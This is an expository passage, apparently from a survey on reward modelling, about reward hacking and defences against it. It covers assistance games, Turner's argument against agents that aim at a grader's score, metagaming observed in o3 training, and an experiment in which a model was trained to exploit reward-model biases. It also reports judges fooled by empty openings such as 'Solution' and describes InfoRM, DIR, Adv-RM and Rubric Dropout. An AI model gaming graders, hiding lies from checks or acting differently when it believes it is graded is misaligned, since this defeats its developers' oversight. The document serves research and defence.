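AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A single network proposes the assistant's next action, estimates future reward, and predicts the person's goal and next action. To evaluate an action, the search samples the person's response from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the predicted goals. Suppose a correctly placed block earns a reward of 1 and a misplaced one earns −1. If the network gives a 70% chance that a wooden block belongs in an empty space,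 placing it there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better to wait for more evidence.

The assistant trained in this way built 27% of the goal. The simulated person placed or removed 158 blocks on average, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair completed more of the house. The researchers attribute the improvement over PPO to separating prediction from action and giving each output its own training loss. The most successful integrated agent described here therefore uses one network but still learns what the person wants and what to do about it as separate tasks.

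In a user study, each participant built the same house once for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

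The study does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF. The imitation-trained assistant, which learned from simulated building and a few sessions with a human expert, corresponds only to the stage of RLHF before reward training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF comparison, because raters would have had to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, which are hard to evaluate.

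### Errors in the assumptions about people

An assistant infers the goal from what a person does, so it needs a model of how people with different goals behave. If that model is wrong, the assistant can become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose it has built a wall four blocks high and thinks the person is equally likely to want three or four. According to its model, someone who wanted three would remove a block within a minute 90% of the time. After a minute without a correction, it puts the chance that the person wants three at only 9%. If the person is busy elsewhere and would have noticed and removed the block only 20% of the time, the correct figure is 44%.

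Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. The two that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions predicted real players badly. These models completed 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning and completed 44% in the same time. Its data on human behaviour came from 18 sessions with five people, so it can't cover much of the variety in how people build.

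People also don't always know what they want. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), a retrospective on an early assistance-game project, gives the example of someone who has never tried durian and doesn't know whether they will like it. An assistant that treats this person's first choice as a settled preference will learn the wrong goal. To avoid that, it has to track what the person believes about their own preferences, which makes the problem much harder.

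The assistant's prior over goals, meaning the probability it assigns to each goal before seeing any behaviour, can also be wrong. AssistanceZero learned its prior from a collection of houses. If someone wanted to build a bridge, the prior would give that goal a very low probability, and the assistant might keep interpreting the bridge as part of a house.

The reward used in simulation is another possible source of error. The true goal is available during training, but someone still has to write a reward based on it. To help PPO, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more by keeping the person from building.

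For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a game in which one model plays a user with a task and another judges, from the task description, whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated user. But the judge is still a separate grader, and its mistakes could be exploitable as Zhou's were. Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest a coding assistant that has to pass tests the user can't see, a design that depends less on a judge's opinion.

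### What the training does not guarantee

An agent trained in an assistance game need not reason about goals in the way the theory describes. Training checks only its behaviour on the training examples, and many internal procedures can produce the same behaviour. When a player removes a block from a wall, one assistant might infer that the wall should be lower, while another might have learned to remove the neighbouring blocks whenever a player removes one. Only the first has the uncertainty about goals that was supposed to make the design safe. Both would correct an overly high wall, but if the player was making a window, the second would take down the wall around it.

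AssistanceZero reduces this concern while its search is running, because the search uses explicit predictions of the goal. But the assistant did equally well when the researchers turned the search off after training and let the network propose actions directly. In that version, the actions need not depend on the predicted goal. A developer can read the prediction, but would have to test whether changing it changes the assistant's actions.

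Assistance games are also hard to solve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy, and proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games may be much easier. The 2026 retrospective nevertheless concludes that such methods were too hard to apply to large models, and that by 2022 training a reward model and optimising against it had become the default.

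### The designs compared

The table lists where exploitable errors can remain in each design and what a developer can examine to find them.

| Design | What is learned | What can be exploited | What can be inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | A scorer, and a policy trained on its scores | Outputs that the scorer overrates | The score of any output, and its difference from the gold reward |
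| Direct preference optimisation | A policy that also implies a reward | Biases in the labels; the loss also leaves outputs outside the comparisons largely unconstrained | The comparisons, and the implicit reward of any text, though its accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's quality |
| Self-judging model | A policy that also gives the verdicts it trains on | Wrong answers that look right to the model, and often to other judges | The verdicts, against answers that the model never sees |
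| Assistance game | A policy that infers the goal; in AssistanceZero, also explicit predictions of the goal and of human actions | Errors in the human model, the prior over goals or the simulated reward | How well the human model predicts real people; in AssistanceZero, also the predicted goal |

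## Should an agent aim at a grader's score?

An agent trained on a reward model might end up trying to write good summaries or trying to get high scores. Agents with either aim behave the same way as long as good summaries get the high scores. Their aims differ in the sense that their choices depend on different predictions. If both agents came to believe that the grader gave rhymes higher scores, only the one trying to get high scores would start to rhyme.

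### An agent whose goal is a high evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents that aim for high evaluations. He imagines a developer who wants diamonds and builds a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the system works as designed, the actor aims only for a high rating.

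A plan can get a high rating by producing many diamonds or by making the grader overestimate how many it will produce, and an actor that aims at the grader's score has no reason to prefer the first kind. This actor is also more dangerous than an agent that finds errors by trial and error, because if it understands the grader, it can work out where the errors are and make a plan that exploits them. It doesn't need to tamper with anything, since the grader can be a calculation inside its own reasoning.

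Turner argues that a better grader would not solve this. In one of his examples, people with greatly enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years studying each plan before they rate it. He expects that some possible plan contains steps that would impair their judgement, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. He expects the same problem with simple goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, so he doesn't attribute the problem to the complexity of human values.

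The grader's task is so hard because there are so many possible plans. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If only a tiny share fool the grader, someone who compares three ordinary plans will almost certainly not encounter one. A very wide search probably will, just as best-of-n finds a rare exploit once n is large enough. A search that deliberately looks for such plans could find one much sooner.

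Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The evidence up to 2023 supported him. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. FAR.AI's researchers had trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. But the opponent could practise against KataGo, and an actor that gets only one attempt at an unfamiliar grader has a harder task.

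### An agent that values the thing itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that wants diamonds. It still predicts what its plans will lead to, and it can overrate a plan by mistake. But a plan that only looks like it will produce diamonds is no use to it, so it has a reason to avoid fooling itself.

The agent can apply the same reasoning to how it searches for plans. If it expects that examining every conceivable plan would turn up one that deceives it, and so lead to fewer diamonds, it will search more narrowly, whereas an actor that wants high ratings would want to find the deceptive plan.

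Turner compares two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly overrates plans that involve time near him. When the first child works this out, he spends less time on his schoolwork and more time near the teacher. Learning about her bias gives the second child no reason to do the same, because he wants to work hard.

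In Turner's view, nobody has to specify the second child's values exactly. One student may care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. A small error in a goal becomes dangerous when an agent searches all possible plans for the one that satisfies the goal best.

Turner objects to an agent that wants a high score from a grader, but he doesn't rule out using a reward model in training. A developer who rewards an agent each time it collects a diamond is using a grader, but the agent may come to want diamonds rather than a high score. Turner suggests producing a diamond-seeking agent this way, starting from a pretrained model. His objection applies to RLHF only if the trained agent ends up wanting the score. He also doesn't object to comparing options before acting, as when someone thinks of five ways to spend the day and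 picks the one that sounds most fun.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that planning may be too useful to give up. Generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest rating is a natural way to build a capable system, and critics know of no safe substitute that works as well. A developer who avoids this method could also lose out to a competitor who uses it. If developers are going to use it anyway, they need a rating function that is safe to plan against.

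Turner answers that he wants to keep planning and give up only the search over all possible plans. He considers that search wasteful because the agent must also protect its judgement against every deceptive plan it might find. In the best-of-n experiments, wider selection often improved results up to a point and then made them worse. This partly supports Turner, but it also shows that some search against an imperfect scorer can help, so a developer still has to decide how much to use.

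Another reply is that people fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies, even though they compare only a few plans at a time and don't want to be deceived. Turner points out that in most such cases someone else was trying to persuade them. His critics respond that many harmful ideologies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as that society, some of it on questions nobody has considered before. The reply is strong against an agent that reasons at length about unfamiliar questions, because wanting to avoid misleading ideas doesn't make the agent able to recognise them.

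The most damaging objection is that instilling the right values may be as hard as specifying the right grader. Suppose a mother tries to teach her child to value hard work, but he comes to value difficult tasks instead. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse. He isn't trying to fool anyone, but his mother still doesn't get what she wanted. The error is now in the child's values instead of in a grader, and a capable agent would pursue the wrong value as effectively as the right one.

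An agent that follows a grader has an advantage when the developer hasn't decided between diamonds and sapphires, because the grader can give its highest rating to a plan that helps the developer decide. An agent that already values diamonds has no such reason to wait for the decision. Assistance games are meant to provide the same benefit by having the agent treat the goal as unknown.

Turner argues that an actor that wants high ratings will try to fool its grader even if training has produced exactly the motivation the developer intended. His critic replies that if everything had gone as intended, the grader would have no errors to exploit. Turner assumes that the developer has instilled the intended goal but that the grader is imperfect, while the critic allows for errors in the instilled goal as well.

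Turner eventually described the dispute as one about difficulty. He thought it would be much easier to train an agent to value diamonds than to train one to want high evaluations, and he took his critic to think the two were about equally hard. Neither had experiments to settle it. Turner's argument is a good reason not to make the score an agent's goal, but it doesn't show that developers can reliably instil a better goal.

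### How reward shapes a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner also argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a reward optimiser, and he doubts that it usually does. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, shows why. After the agent produces an output y for a prompt x, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

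(r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more likely. The reward determines only the size of the step and whether it makes the output more or less likely. The policy doesn't receive r as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to predict or represent r.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because it had never acted to get the button pressed before then, so training has not strengthened that motive.

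Training that selects agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when the trash is in the bin, it will get as much reward by wanting a clean room as by wanting the reward. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most human desires are for other things.

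In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricts the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. PPO normally trains a second network to predict reward, but that network only helps calculate the updates and doesn't choose actions. Other algorithms do choose actions by their predicted reward. Value iteration, for example, calculates the long-term reward available from every state, and under ideal conditions it provably finds the policy that earns the most. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would send the agent there. Turner objects that the proof doesn't apply to real agents, because they can't try everything.

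He leaves two gaps that matter for language models. He had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained model, whose data may already include a great deal of text about graders and rewards. He also accepts that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, because attention to the score can help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while skill at one doesn't help with the other.

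Errors in the grader add to the pressure on an agent to aim at the score. Suppose two agents do equally well on 980 of 1,000 tasks. On the other 20, the grader accepts a shortcut and rejects honest work. An agent that wants the score and recognises the shortcut earns 20 points more than one that works honestly, so training favours it. With an accurate grader, the two would earn the same. Improving the reward model therefore prevents individual exploits and also makes training less likely to produce an agent that looks for them. An agent can still pick up a particular shortcut as a habit without wanting the score in general.

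### Learned value functions as internal graders

Some actor-critic agents plan ahead and choose between plans using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward each plan will lead to. AssistanceZero's search uses a network in this way. These agents receive the real reward only after they act.

*Reward Function Design* points out that the value function comes to closely approximate the reward on familiar plans but can be badly wrong about new ones, which an inventive agent proposes all the time. Normally the reward corrects the value function after a mistake, but a low reward comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function.

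The post's clearest example is that many people avoid addictive drugs, even though taking them would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values. This is admirable in a person, but if an AI agent did something similar, its developer would find it much harder to predict what the agent would end up trying to do.

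The example supports Turner's claim that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. It also raises a difficulty for his alternative, because an agent that values diamonds still needs some way to judge which plans will produce them. The agent in Turner's code sketch uses an internal diamond evaluator for this. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one if the evaluator rates the result higher, and repeats until it finds no improvement. A critic pointed out that this looks like optimisation against a grader. Turner distinguishes between using the rating to find diamonds, as this agent does, and pursuing the rating itself.

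Choosing the plan with the highest rating favours overrated plans, as with the noisy scorer described earlier, whether the agent wants diamonds or the rating itself. But only the agent that wants diamonds has a reason to allow for such errors and look for independent evidence.

More training doesn't simply fix the value function either. According to *Reward Function Design*, it makes the agent's desires fit the reward function more closely, including the reward function's mistakes. For instance, if human approval counts towards the reward, the agent may learn to value approval it gets by threats. But if the developer stops training early, the agent keeps a rough version of the intended goal that may fail in new situations. The post offers no general solution to this dilemma.

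A related problem affects rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. If the grader catches only some lies, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. The post argues that the agent will eventually learn to avoid getting caught. It supports this prediction, which concerns future systems that learn mainly through reinforcement learning, with argument rather than an experiment.

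### A model trained to please reward models

An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 shows that a language model can acquire a general tendency to do what it believes reward models score highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 reward model biases that the researchers had invented. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

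They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five. The trained model also exploited those five, which it had only read about. It seems to have learned to use its beliefs about what reward models favour, since a set of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not explain behaviour that nobody had reinforced.

The researchers gave the agent both its beliefs about reward-model biases and practice in exploiting those biases, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training leads to the same result. But ordinary training does contain weaker versions of both. Published research describes real biases of reward models, and an agent may read it during pretraining. If the reward model used later has some of those biases, training will reward the agent for exploiting them. The experiment makes it plausible that exploitation could then spread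 to biases the agent has read about but never tried to exploit.

### Models that reason about their graders

By 2026, researchers had seen models reason about grading without having built them to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI discuss this reasoning, which they call metagaming. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes how metagaming increased during part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model. That part targeted capabilities and came before any safety training, so safety training can't have caused the increase.

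OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, the model's reasoning in some scenarios was so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model had classified its situation as training or a test. A model can also misjudge what the grader rewards. For example, it may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following them.

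*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what a grader will reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning also appears in ordinary requests to fix bugs, where a model may consider what hidden tests are likely to check.

Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that a model wants the grader's approval. A programmer with vague instructions may think about the likely tests to work out what the customer needs. To tell these motives apart, researchers can change what a model believes about its grader. Suppose they teach one copy of a model that graders prefer short answers and another that graders prefer long ones, while the user's needs stay the same. If the copies' answers then differ in length, the model is responding to what it believes the grader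 prefers. The paper's measure of reward-seeking uses contrasting beliefs of this kind.

A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of whether it aims at the score. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), requests open with a paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether the first model mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader's wishes as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Only giving the grader's wishes as a reason is evidence that the score influenced the decision, and the written reasons may not be the real ones.

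Opinions differ on how well reward-seeking describes current models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that everyday experience doesn't fit a model that seeks reward unconditionally, because such a model would be less trustworthy and much more annoying to use, and would waste a lot of time and money on pointless strategies. A critic in the same discussion thinks this scepticism is empirically wrong and says that evidence against it is accumulating across models.

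Both sides could be partly right if a model pursues the score only when it believes someone is grading it. Good behaviour in everyday use would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves during training, where pursuing the score leads it to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers can check for this by testing the model in both settings, on tasks where the best-scoring answer differs from the best answer.

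## Building a reward model that is harder to exploit

Developers can leave an agent fewer reward model errors to exploit, whether or not the agent is aiming for a high score. They can start before training the agent, with the comparisons that the reward model learns from.

### How an irrelevant feature earns points

Good answers tend to share features besides quality. They may be longer than bad ones, sound more confident, use more formatting or agree with the user. Because the labels don't include reasons, a reward model can fit them by rewarding these features instead.

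Suppose labellers care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time. One reward model gives 2.2 points for accuracy, a second gives 2.2 points for length, and a third gives 1.1 points for each. The table shows how often labellers prefer the first answer in a pair, and how often each reward model predicts they will.

| First answer v. second answer | Labellers | 2.2 for accuracy | 1.1 for each | 2.2 for length |
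|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long v. inaccurate and short | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accurate and short v. inaccurate and long | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Long v. short, equally accurate | 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

If the dataset contains only pairs like those in the top row, all three reward models fit it equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. A network tends to learn the feature that is easier to detect in the text, which here is length. An agent trained on the last reward model would get full reward for long, wrong answers. The same problem could arise with agreement, confident tone or formatting instead of length.

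Wang and colleagues call these "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many qualities into one score. They are also easy to produce, since adding headings to every answer is easier for an agent than improving its reasoning. If a language model supplies the labels, the reward model also learns the language model's stylistic preferences.

The link breaks when the dataset also contains matched pairs, which a developer can make by editing an answer in only one respect. Padding an accurate answer without adding information gives a pair like those in the bottom row, on which labellers should split evenly. Inserting an error while keeping the length and tone gives a pair where only accuracy can explain the labellers' preference. In this simplified example, the reward model that rewards only accuracy fits best once the data include both the top and bottom rows.

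A few matched pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 71,600 clean comparisons and added falsely labelled pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting, with the formatted answer always marked as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The trained reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. So few pairs were probably enough because only formatting could explain their labels. These percentages measure how consistent the preference was and not how much reward it added, but an agent can collect even a small bonus on every answer.

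Comparing the average winner with the average loser isn't enough to rule out a bias. In a public dataset that Li and colleagues used, the winning texts were shorter on average than the losing ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Yet the scores of a reward model trained on it correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because the longer answers there may have been better. A test with matched pairs would settle the question.

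### Stripping information from the representation

Nobody can make matched pairs for every irrelevant feature, so some methods restrict what the reward model can learn from the comparisons it has. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on more models.

In InfoRM, a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers with random noise added, and a small network computes the score from that list. For each comparison, training maximises

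log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) − λ · (KL for the winner + KL for the loser).

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of an answer's noisy numbers is from a standard normal distribution, which serves as the reference for every answer. A number that doesn't depend on the answer can match this reference exactly and add no penalty. If a number has a variance of 1 and its average shifts from 0 to 2 to signal a feature, the divergence is 2 nats, so the penalty is 0.2 when λ = 0.1. Training keeps the signal only if it improves label prediction by more than the penalty.

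This removes details that don't help predict the labels. But length helps when the preferred responses are usually longer, and Li and colleagues object that a general bottleneck can't guarantee its removal. In the top row of the invented table, a bottleneck could keep length and discard accuracy if length took fewer bits to encode.

Miao and colleagues trained agents with PPO on InfoRM and on ordinary reward models, then had GPT-4 compare their answers. The table shows how often the InfoRM agent won and lost; the other comparisons were ties.

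| Agent | Helpfulness, v. ordinary | Helpfulness, v. ordinary with KL penalty | Harmlessness, v. ordinary | Harmlessness, v. ordinary with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 59% to 14% | 64% to 10% | 64% to 8% | 35% to 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% to 9% | 71% to 9% | 69% to 10% | 38% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% to 13% | 62% to 15% | 70% to 6% | 30% to 38% |
| Llama3-8B | 41% to 20% | 63% to 12% | 69% to 7% | 25% to 27% |

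InfoRM clearly did better on helpfulness. On harmlessness, most of its advantage disappeared when the agent trained on the ordinary reward model had a KL penalty, which the InfoRM agent in these comparisons did not have. This is consistent with the training curves, in which agents trained on the ordinary reward model without a penalty got much worse late in training. InfoRM prevented this decline on helpfulness but only reduced it on harmlessness.

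Li and colleagues' method, DIR, targets a bias that the developer names in advance. To counter length bias, for example, each comparison gets an extra label for whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The reward model learns to predict preferences while making the label harder for the classifier to predict.

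In one test, researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to most of the training data, more often to preferred answers than to rejected ones. They then added it to the rejected answers in a set of test comparisons. The accuracy of an ordinary reward model fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, InfoRM's from 86.4% to 84.0%, and DIR's from 87.2% to 86.2%.

Li and colleagues also trained agents with PPO in their experiments on length bias. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.2% on nine ability benchmarks with DIR, 62.8% with InfoRM and 63.3% with a popular open reward model. Most of DIR's lead over InfoRM came from one trivia test. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR averaged 67.5% and InfoRM 66.8%. A cruder remedy, subtracting 0.001 points per token, lowered the average to 61.4%.

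InfoRM doesn't need a list of biases, but it may leave some in place. DIR acts directly, but only on the biases a developer lists. Removing a feature that is partly legitimate, such as length when a question needs a detailed answer, also removes some information about quality.

### Training on exploits found on purpose

Instead of listing biases, a developer can train an agent to find answers that the reward model overrates, then add them to the training data as bad examples. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It works as follows:

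1. Train two reward models on the same comparisons with the data in a different order.
2. Train an attacking agent to write answers that the first reward model scores above the average ordinary answer and the second scores very low. Its reward is the first score minus about ten times the second.
3. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
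4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and label the ordinary one as better.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat.

No person checks the new labels, so the method relies on strong disagreement indicating low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with a gold reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking agent's answers.

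The attack also worked on large published reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the errors in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

After two rounds of adding exploits, the attack no longer succeeded. Agents trained on the new reward model outperformed the original agent for two to three times as many steps as agents trained on an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best gold reward was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The strongest competing method was RRM, which adds pairs in which the losing answer is a random answer to a different prompt. Such an answer can be long, confident and well formatted without being relevant,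 so these features no longer predict the winner.

Adv-RM needed 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 that ordinary RLHF needed. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the trained agents worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another. The attack also can't find an error that both reward models make.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) altered answers with typing errors, word substitutions and irrelevant sentences, and penalised the reward model whenever an altered answer scored higher than the original. Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against the others, while training against a combination protected more broadly and reduced exploitation in RLHF. They also found that a reward model can appear more robust than it is if the attack is too short. Their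 own attacks ran for up to 512 steps and tried 256 variants at each step.

A detector trained on an attacking agent's answers can also lower the reward for suspicious answers during the main agent's training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose this method in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*.

### Language models as judges

A reward model that returns a single score takes little compute to run but doesn't explain the score. A language model used as a judge can compare an answer with a reference solution and write out its reasoning. A developer can then read why the judge accepted an answer, though the judge can still accept one with no content.

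Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The agent's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question and the correct answer but still marked these responses correct.

The researchers then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Some were stock openings in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often different judges accepted them.

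| Judge | Average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 gradings | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A low average rate of false acceptances gives little protection, because an agent needs only one response that the reward model wrongly accepts. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted the response "Let's solve this problem step by step." more than half of the time, although it contains no answer.

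To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. Such a sentence typically restates the task without solving anything. None of the ten test responses was among the added sentences, so the judge had not memorised them. The judge's agreement with human graders hardly changed. The 160,000 ordinary gradings produced most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and the added sentences removed most of the remaining errors.

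Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce errors. The larger Qwen model's average error fell from 67% to 51%, but the smaller one's rose from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions worked better for mathematics, where a judge can compare the response with the reference answer without needing the question. The larger model's error fell from 88% to zero on the school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions.

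Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed responses, without training a new agent on it. They note that empty phrases might also work at the end of an answer, such as where a model appears to check its own work. An agent in training could find such phrases even if the judge rejects every known opening phrase.

### Rubrics and Rubric Dropout

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria written for each prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. People can read the criteria, but an agent can meet some of them without answering well. For example, one medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a certain elbow injury, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Other criteria, such as being well organised, recur across many prompts, so an agent can use one template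 to earn points on all of those prompts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how far this goes. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the agent's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score served as the gold reward. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

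On the medical task, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter agent peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On the science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

At every training step, Rubric Dropout removes a new random selection of each rubric's criteria from the reward, usually 30% or 50% of them, but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by being judged on easier ones. The final evaluation uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

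Dropping criteria at random still leaves an incentive to exploit them. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept. One answer beats the group's average by one point on each of four criteria, and another beats it by four points on a single criterion. After dropout, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for the broad lead and 2 for the narrow lead, which is either four points or nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows general improvement. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of scores in the group.

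The table gives average results over steps 400 to 600. The training reward is the proxy score on the training prompts with the full rubric.

| Agent size | Criteria dropped | Medical gold | Medical training reward | Science gold | Science training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 28.2% | 98.0% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| 8B | 30% | 29.2% | 97.8% | 56.8% | 96.3% |
| 8B | 50% | 30.1% | 97.6% | 57.4% | 95.7% |
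| 4B | None | 23.2% | 96.9% | 41.6% | 96.2% |
| 4B | 30% | 23.9% | 97.1% | 47.0% | 96.7% |
| 4B | 50% | 26.2% | 96.8% | 43.7% | 96.8% |
| 1.7B | None | 16.3% | 97.2% | 34.4% | 92.7% |
| 1.7B | 30% | 18.0% | 97.0% | 36.8% | 92.5% |
| 1.7B | 50% | 16.3% | 96.6% | 37.8% | 92.2% |

Training reward fell by at most 0.6 points, and in several runs it rose. Gold score improved more on science than on medicine. For the largest agent, the gains were mostly on criteria that require content, such as comparing methods or explaining limitations.

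The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because nearly all of its results come from single training runs. Yang and colleagues repeated the run for the 4-billion-parameter medical agent with 50% dropout. The gold score was 23.1% in the repeat, compared with 26.2% in the first run and 23.2% without dropout. Most of the medical gains are smaller than the 3.1-point difference between these two runs with the same settings. The largest science agent's gains of six to seven points are harder to attribute to chance.

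Dropout also reduced the decline without stopping it. The largest science agent lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. The peaks were close, at 31.5% and 31.2% for the largest agent on the medical task. Dropout therefore helps little if a developer can use a gold judge to stop training at the peak, and is more useful when nobody knows where the peak is.

The share of criteria dropped also matters. On the medical task, dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower gold score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Keeping all the criteria but giving more weight to those on which the sampled answers differed most also lowered the gold score.

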